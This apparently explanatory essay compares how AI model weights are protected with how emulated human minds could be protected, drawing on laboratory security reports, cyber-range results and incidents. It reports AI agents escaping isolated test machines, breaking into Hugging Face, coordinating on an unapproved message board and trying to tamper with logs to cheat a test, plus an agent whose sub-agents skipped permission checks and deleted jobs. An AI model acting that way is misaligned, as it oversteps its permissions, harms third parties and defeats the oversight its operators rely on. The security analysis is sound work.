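When Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, introduced a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls. A second person has to authorize access to weights, and employees' computers run only approved software. The company also began setting limits, which it called preliminary, on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, so that a thief copying terabytes would set off an alarm or need a very long time.

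Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 also lists attackers that the protections are not designed to stop. These include state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access.

The same report's list of ten notable controls does not include confidential computing, the use of trusted execution environments. The company may still use it, since the list is a selection. RAND calls for it at level 4, and in 2024 described it as a strategic next step that was not ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps in the technology. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to keep the host out of their memory.

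Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that every program using a model's weights access them through a narrow, hardened interface that is monitored for theft. The recommendation alone does not show how far Google has implemented it.

AI laboratories find isolation the hardest part of protecting model weights. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to learn how much the restrictions would slow its staff. It had not tried to add comparable physical security. It now plans to put some systems that run models into isolated environments soon, and aims to complete most of a wider list of security improvements by July 2027.

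Outsiders can check little of this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the companies' internal models, puts the leading laboratories at roughly RAND's level 3, which fits Anthropic's description of itself. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report stated that no leading developer, including Anthropic, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version of Anthropic's report withholds caveats about six of the ten controls and does not identify the six.

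The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of these reports but has not done so. The filters were off for eleven months before anyone noticed, because the setting that disabled them also stopped the system from logging what they would have caught. The incident didn't expose any weights, but a failure in weight security could also go unnoticed, which is a good reason to want an audit.

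### Leaks, break-ins and copying by questions

Two leading AI models have already leaked without a break-in. In early 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND counts one of these as a certain case, and the other as an arguable case, of a model among the best of its time leaking permanently. A brain scan could leak in the same way from a hospital or research group that received it lawfully.

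Intruders have also reached targets other than weights at AI companies. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. In April 2026, contractors who labelled data for Anthropic used a flaw in a vendor's platform to get a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, closed off the route the same day, and reported that nobody had reached any weights.

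Revoking the key ended that incident for Anthropic. If the key had given access to an emulated person, the contractors would have had two weeks to question them, and revoking it would not have erased the answers. Limits on outgoing data would not have helped either, since an answer such as a password is only a few characters long.

Someone can also copy much of what a model can do without taking its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. OpenAI claimed in January 2025 to have evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with its models. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they clearly improve a model at risky tasks such as hacking. To make its answers less useful for distillation, Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase some of the main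 model's reasoning. When Anthropic trained other models on the resulting text, the defence clearly reduced what they learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

Distillation, which trains a model on another's outputs, would be a lesser threat to a mind than to an AI model, because it copies skills much better than it copies people. An employer could train a good accounting model on an emulated accountant's work, just as it could on a living accountant's, but the model would not have the accountant's childhood memories unless they came up at work. Defending against distillation would also mean paraphrasing what the accountant says before anyone hears it, which would be intolerable in a conversation with a friend.

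An AI laboratory also has secrets beyond its model weights, such as better training methods. In a later study, RAND lists 44 ways to obtain these secrets, which it judges harder to protect than the weights because they are spread among many people. The rules for turning a connectome into a working mind would be a similar secret.

### Nine points of comparison

| | Model weights | A mind |
|---|---|---|
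| File size | Terabytes | About 3 to 10 petabytes |
| Who a theft harms | The developer, and the public if the thief misuses the model | The original, every copy the thief runs, and people whose secrets they know |
| Can the owner replace it? | Yes, by training a better model and retiring the old one | No |
| How long it keeps its value | Probably a few years at most | As long as anyone wants the person or what they know |
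| Can it sit behind a narrow interface? | Yes for customers, with difficulty for researchers | Easily while stored, at a personal cost while running |
| Contact with the world | Requests and answers | Friends, news, work and a way to leave |
| Backups | A few identical copies of a file that doesn't change | Several, which the host must keep refreshing |
| Who pays for defence | The developer, from sales to many customers | The person, their family, an employer or the host |
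| Can it object or testify? | Weights cannot; a running model can report problems, but has no recognized claim to its weights | Yes while running, if the host lets the message out |

A mind's size makes it much harder to steal over a network than AI model weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the appeal of limiting outgoing data: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, however they got in. With a limit of 2 megabits a second, about enough for one video call, a thief who used the whole allowance would need three months to take 2 terabytes of weights, but about a thousand years to take an 8-petabyte mind.

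*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that thieves can compress a model more heavily than its owner would, so its size protects it less. Compressing 2 terabytes to 200 gigabytes would cut the time needed to steal it from three months to nine days. The same might be true of a mind, but a thief who compressed it carelessly could end up with a damaged person.

The advantage also shrinks as more emulations run in one building. A thousand emulations on video calls would need an upload limit a thousand times higher than one would, and a thief who could use all of it could steal one of them in a year. But the thief would have to disguise the theft as video calls, and people would notice if their calls stopped working.

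Backups are harder to fit under the limit. If 1 percent of an 8-petabyte mind changes each day, the daily update for an off-site backup is 80 terabytes, nearly 4,000 times as much data as the video call sends. Thiergart and colleagues faced the same problem when they considered training a model across several buildings, and they proposed moving any data above the limit on encrypted drives. A van could carry a mind's backups the same way, but a thief could then try to steal the drives in transit.

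Model weights need much less backup. They stay the same after training, so a few copies made once are enough, and a developer that lost them all could train the model again. RAND includes less secure copies of sensitive data among its 38 routes of attack, and a laboratory can reduce that risk by keeping very few copies under tight control. Keeping so few copies of an emulated person would lower the risk of theft but raise the risk of death.

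### How long a thief's copy is worth having

Meta's leak mattered less within five months, because in July 2023 the company released a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Stolen weights usually lose value while a thief holds them, but someone who steals a mind may keep it until it is cheap enough to run.

Stolen weights can do harm even if they lose their value quickly. Thiergart and colleagues worry most about models that can do AI research by themselves, because a rival who stole one could use it to build the next model, and a few months might be enough. Stolen weights could also help someone make a weapon, which is why Anthropic's (2026) policy proposal classes both theft and malicious alteration of a powerful model's weights as critical safety incidents. One theft of weights could therefore hurt many more people than one theft of a mind, even if the mind stays valuable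 for longer.

The owner of a brain scan would need to keep it secret for the rest of the century, whereas an AI lab can plan to keep a model's weights secret until the model after next comes out.

### Defences that would confine the person

Narrow interfaces work for weights because, as RAND notes, most people who use a model never need to read the file. At level 3, RAND would let even authorized staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard. A stored scan would need even less access, because nobody has to consult it from day to day. Its owner could encrypt it and keep the drives in a vault, connected to nothing. The same isolation would slow a laboratory's research but would barely inconvenience the owner of a stored scan, which makes the scan easier to protect than weights in use.

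A running mind could also live behind a narrow interface, but the person might be miserable. Much of what they see and hears could come from a simulation inside the protected building, so only calls, letters and work would have to cross the boundary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a much narrower interface for the most capable AI models, which would answer with only a few bits at a time while a weaker model outside wrote the full reply. A person restricted this way could only answer yes-or-no questions.

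Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a separate area until software and people had checked it for hidden attacks, though they admit that today's checks cannot reliably catch a skilled attacker. For an emulated person, this would mean that strangers read every message from home before it arrived, and it would give the host an excuse to block messages it disliked.

Anthropic's method for detecting tampering would not transfer directly either. Its prototype checks that a model's answers really come from a particular set of weights. Weights stay the same from one answer to the next, so the owner can compare them with a fixed fingerprint, but an emulation's state changes constantly. The people protecting an emulation could fingerprint the rules it runs on, but to check its state they might have to start from the previous day's snapshot, replay the recorded input and compare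 the results. If emulations are conscious, a second copy would then live through that whole day.

Anthropic also wants central records of all its important AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of theft or sabotage. This is sensible for a company monitoring its own property, but the same monitoring of an emulated person would create a complete record of their conversations, held by the party they have most reason to fear.

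Weight security cannot remove that fear, because it assumes that the owner and the guard are on the same side. Anthropic's ten controls don't protect the weights from Anthropic, and nobody expects them to. The closest thing to such protection is in the company's 2026 policy, which, as Zvi reads it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recommends that the whole industry reach RAND's level 4 and protect weights from insiders up to and including the chief executive. That would help protect an emulation from a rogue manager, but not from a company acting as a whole.

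Thiergart and colleagues also count a model that tries to copy itself out of the facility as an insider threat. An emulated person with a cruel host would have good reason to try the same thing. Chomanski proposes that emulations should be able to change hosts, which requires a full copy to leave the current host. That host could refuse on security grounds and sound reasonable. One solution would be to let the person, or friends who hold the key, authorize a transfer that the host cannot veto. But a thief could then try to trick the person into authorizing one, which is not possible with weights stored on a disk.

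Two-person approval transfers better from model weights to minds, provided one of the two people doesn't work for the company hosting the mind. If opening a snapshot required keys from both an employee and a friend of the emulated person, a dishonest company could not open it alone. The friend would have to be reachable at any hour, because a mind that crashed would stay halted until they answered.

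Some failures that only inconvenience the staff of an AI lab could seriously harm an emulated mind. In an incident that Anthropic disclosed in August, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents that could skip the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of running jobs. No one was monitoring these agents, so staff found out only because the jobs were gone. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. If the computers had been running emulations, each deleted job might have been a person, who would have lost everything they had learned since their last snapshot.

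### Would a private person get a laboratory's protection?

The best argument that early emulations would be protected as well as AI model weights is that they would be expensive to run. At $40,000 an hour, one emulation would cost about $350 million a year. If security at the level of an AI laboratory's cost $100 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add less than a third to the cost of running one emulation. The host would probably also use the same kind of data centre as the AI companies, with the same guards, locks and limits on outgoing data already in place. The host would also have its own reason to keep the files secret, since the first working model of a human mind would be worth a great deal to a competitor.

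Stored scans would not benefit from this. The same $100 million, shared among a thousand stored people, would cost each of them $100,000 a year, or $5 million over fifty years. Sharing it among a million people would cut the yearly cost to $100 each, but at 8 petabytes each, their scans would fill about half of all the storage that existed in 2025. A large collection would also be a more tempting target, because one break-in could expose everyone in it.

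The laboratories also have weaker motives to protect a mind than to protect weights. They protect weights partly to keep their lead over competitors, and partly because governments and the public fear what a stolen model could do. Stealing a private person's mind would not help their competitors and would rarely threaten anyone else. But a laboratory would guard a scan of its chief scientist as carefully as its weights, since the scan would contain much of the know-how that RAND finds hard to protect. A government would guard a scan of one of its spies just as carefully.

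A mind protected as well as Anthropic claims to protect its model weights would be secure only against most criminals and ordinary insiders. That level of security would probably have stopped the intruder at Vastaamo, who needed no password. It would not be designed to stop a state that wanted a particular dissident, or an employee with regular access to the machines. Ai.rud.is also relays Anthropic's warning that theft becomes more attractive as companies close the legitimate ways of getting access to a model. Similarly, a thief who could not reach a well-guarded running emulation might look for an old backup of the same person.

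A law could partly make up for hosts' lack of motive by requiring them to meet a set security level, like those on RAND's scale, and to report every theft. Without such a law, the first people emulated would probably get roughly the protection that model weights get, because so much money would depend on them. People whose scans were only in storage would more likely get the weaker protection that 23andMe's customers got, unless they had encrypted their scans first and kept the keys elsewhere.

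## Whether attackers or defenders are gaining

RAND's security levels describe protection against today's attackers, but the first human emulation may be decades away. Eckersley and Sandberg argued that the safety of emulation depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Some AI models can now carry out a whole attack unaided, so testers can measure their ability by counting how often they succeed. Programmers also use AI to find and repair flaws, but the benefit to defenders is harder to measure because a repair protects only the computers that receive it.

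### AI models against simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. Taking over one network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Cooling Tower imitates a site with industrial equipment, and Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive research.

| Network | Model | Reported | Runs completed |
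|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

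The April result was the first time any model had completed The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is the source of the May figures. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, ten attempts each would still produce a gap as wide as 3 to 6 in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five by chance.

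The first two networks were also easy targets. The models started with a foothold inside, nobody was watching for them, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI wrote in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Zero Energy was AISI's attempt at a harder test. Its designers divided the network into corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed the internal traffic, installed software on the machines to block attacks, and left no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had taken control of the research section in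 every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs and explains that an unrelated fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's. Twelve successes in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate below 78 percent would achieve that less than one time in 20.

The attacks were cheap too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A thousand such runs would cost $168,000, less than half the median ransom payment Coveware reported. Criminals would have other costs, but the price of the AI would do little to deter them.

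AISI also listed ways the test was easier than a real attack. It had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. An error in the network's setup let the models start further inside than AISI had intended, though without any passwords. One Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, the machines lacked the latest security updates, and no human or AI defender was on duty. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer-security agency, said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many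 real ones.

In the earlier model of stolen computing, *g* is how fast attackers capture machines and *r* is how fast owners take them back. These tests provide some evidence about *g* but almost none about *r*, because they included no defenders.

Real products are harder targets, and the security company Irregular has tested GPT-6 Astra on some. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63 percent on easy challenges, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent on hard ones, up from 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. A host as well protected as those targets would have been safe from both models in these tests, but the next model might be able to break in.

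AISI has also estimated how fast attackers' tools are improving. It gives AI models security tasks, assigns each task the time a human expert would need, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models beat the new trend. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so the test can barely measure the newest models.

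This trend can't reliably be projected as far as the first emulation. If the length of task doubled every 4.7 months for twenty years from 16 minutes, models would be completing tasks that take an expert about 70 billion years. The trend is good evidence that attacks are getting easier this year and next, but not of what attackers will be able to do in 2045. Even if it held, it would not show whether attackers or defenders were gaining, because it leaves out defence.

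### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real companies without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on computers meant to be isolated from the internet, with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

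Wijk and Cotra, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. They describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In his own summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents shared an unapproved message board. The agents had been trying to cheat on a test, including by trying to tamper with logs. An emulated person's friends would rely on such logs to find out whether anyone had copied that person.

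OpenAI was slow to understand what the agents were doing. They first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this within days. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other missed warnings. A security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, 54 days after the agents first reached the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days after the agents first ran commands on its servers.

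A thief with sole use of a 10-gigabit line could copy about 540 terabytes in five days, or 7 percent of an 8-petabyte mind, and nearly three quarters of it in 54 days. Detection as fast as Hugging Face's would therefore probably have stopped a theft over the network. It would not have prevented an intruder from halting or altering an emulated person, since anyone with administrator access can do either in seconds.

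This episode is better evidence about real defences than any simulation, because both companies had live systems and security staff. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that four versions of Claude breached other organisations' systems in a separate incident. But a handful of incidents cannot show how often such attacks succeed, because nobody has counted the failures. The agents also began inside OpenAI's network and used its computing power, whereas a criminal would first have to get in and pay for the computing. A host that uses AI agents to run its data centre would, like OpenAI, already have potential intruders inside its network.

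### Finding the flaws first

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for programs that find and repair software flaws automatically. In the final, the organisers planted 70 flaws. The seven teams' programs found 54 of them, or 77 percent, and repaired 43, at about $152 a fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, the programs had found 37 percent of the planted flaws. Four of the programs became free for any software maintainer to download as soon as the contest ended in August 2025.

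These figures are impressive, but 27 of the 70 planted flaws were still there at the end, and an attacker may need only one. Suppose an attacker has an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each remaining flaw. With 27 left, the attacker has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one. If the owner keeps searching until only one is left, that chance falls to 10 percent. Finding most of the flaws therefore makes the owner only a little safer, and most of the benefit comes from finding the last few.

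AI is also fixing software that people use. Google DeepMind announced in October 2025 that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. In Britain, two government pilot schemes have used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in official systems, ITPro reports. But outsiders have also used AI to write worthless reports of flaws, which maintainers then have to deal with. The team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after receiving too many of these reports. People still have to check whether a reported flaw is real, and many small projects have nobody with the time.

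A fix does nothing until somebody installs it. The ESXiArgs campaign, which locked thousands of hypervisors in 2023, appears to have used a flaw that VMware had fixed two years before. The Record reports that British officials have warned for years that organisations apply fixes unevenly. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A host that installs fixes after a week is safe if attackers need a month to exploit what they learn, but it is exposed for six days each time if AI lets them do it in a day. Haigh now tells organisations to close flaws within hours.

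Emulation hosts might install security fixes more slowly than most computer operators. Installing a fix often means restarting the machine, and even a short restart would be a long interruption for one of the fast emulations Hanson describes. The host could avoid this by moving the emulation to another machine first. Updating the program that simulates the neurons would be harder, because a small change in how it rounds numbers might alter the person's moods or memory. Owners would want to test such a change for months, and attackers could exploit the unfixed flaw during that time.

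### Software with a proof

Programmers can sometimes prove that a program has no flaws of certain kinds, which is much better than searching for them. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system reduced to its essentials. It shares out memory and processor time and decides which programs may communicate. In 2009 an Australian team completed the first proof, which shows that the kernel's code, about 8,700 lines, does exactly what a mathematical specification requires. A computer checks every step. The proof rules out the memory errors that many attacks exploit, among other flaws. Later proofs show that, when set up correctly, the kernel stops programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission.

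The proof assumes that the processor and memory work as their makers describe. The original version also assumed that the start-up code and several hundred lines of low-level code were correct. The proof does not cover secrets that leak through how long an operation takes, or the programs that run on top of the kernel. It also doesn't help if an administrator gives an intruder's program permission to read everything. DDRop breaks the assumption about memory, so a hostile host could use it to defeat even a kernel with no bugs.

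Program size is the other limit. The first proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. At the same rate per line of code, a million-line program would take 2,300 person-years to verify, and the Linux kernel has around 40 million lines. AI could greatly reduce this work, and nobody would have to trust the AI, because a small checking program can verify any proof it writes. People would still have to make sure that the specification describes the right behavior.

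A kernel proved correct would suit an emulation fairly well, because it could isolate the mind from the simulated world and the mail program, which would be large and full of flaws. An intruder who took over the mail program could then forge or withhold letters but could not copy the person. The weak point is the firmware and drivers for the chips that run the emulation, which are large programs that nobody has proved correct.

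The 2009 proof is the most durable evidence on either side. A test of an AI model goes out of date with the next model, but the proof will remain valid for the 2009 code however much hacking improves. Attackers can get around it only by exploiting something the proof assumes.

### Whether the flaws run out

One argument that defenders will win in the end is that a program changed only to fix flaws has a finite number of them, and each repair removes one for good. The owner can search the full code before release with the same AI tools an attacker would use, so an attacker who comes later with equally good tools should find little that the owner missed. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, adds that AI can help defenders detect and respond to intrusions.

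This works only if the owner gets the best tools first. The successors to GPT-5.6 Sol compromised a network on every attempt, though GPT-5.6 Sol itself never had. Haigh says that, on AISI's figures, models anyone can download lag the best ones by four to six months, and he expects models as capable as Astra to be downloadable during 2027. During that lag, an owner with access to a restricted model can repair flaws that most criminals cannot yet find. This head start is shrinking, since AISI put the lag at six to ten months in 2025. It does not help against a government that has its own leading model.

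The number of flaws is also finite only if the code stays the same. Hosts will add features, buy new chips and replace programs, and each change can introduce new flaws. An emulation company would at least start without old systems, but after fifty years it would have many, including some that staff were afraid to change because a person was running on them.

Attackers can succeed without software flaws. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the NCSC found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of these, phishing and the misuse of genuine accounts, work even when the software has no flaws. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides have comparable AI tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to activities that people can still do better,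 such as physical operations and the use of insiders.

In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, blames an expected rise in incidents on old weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find at great scale. If he is right, attackers are gaining mostly because defenders have not done things they already know how to do. A determined host could do them, but decades of warnings have not persuaded most organisations to. The NCSC received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant, but such counts don't show which side is gaining, because they rise when more people attack or when more victims report.

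The most likely outcome is probably that software becomes much harder to break into, while the security of people, buildings and suppliers improves slowly. Emulations would then be well protected against outsiders attacking remotely, but still vulnerable to their hosts.

### What this means for a scan and for a person

Whether an attacker ever succeeds in stealing a mind matters more than who is ahead on average, because nobody can undo the copying. Suppose a running emulation has a 1 percent chance of being stolen each year. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one theft is about 40 percent. If defences improved so that the yearly chance halved every decade, the chance of the emulation ever being stolen would be only about 18 percent. Lasting improvement would therefore help a lot, but about half of the remaining risk would fall in the first ten years, when the hosts have the least experience.

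An encrypted scan kept offline avoids most of this contest, because better network hacking does not help attackers reach it. If one in a hundred drives fails each year, four of the 400 drives holding an 8-petabyte scan will need replacing annually, and someone has to read all the others to check them. A machine that is never connected to a network could do this in a day or two by reading the drives in parallel. The remaining dangers are theft of the drives, a dishonest technician, a tampered machine and a broken cipher, and AI-driven software repair helps least against these.

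A running emulation could have the same isolation only by giving up contact with the outside world. A compromise would be to run many emulations in one sealed building, where they could have neighbours, work and families without any outside connection. They would still need software updates and news, and OpenAI's experience suggests that a few exceptions can be enough to undo the isolation. Its agents had no general internet access, but they got online through a service that had access for downloading software.

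Somebody who has only been scanned can also wait to be run. If defence is improving, a person whose scan stays in a vault for the first thirty years would avoid the most dangerous period, and computing would be cheaper when they woke. They would also lose thirty years with everyone they knew, and would depend on the storage company to survive that long and to start them when it promised to.
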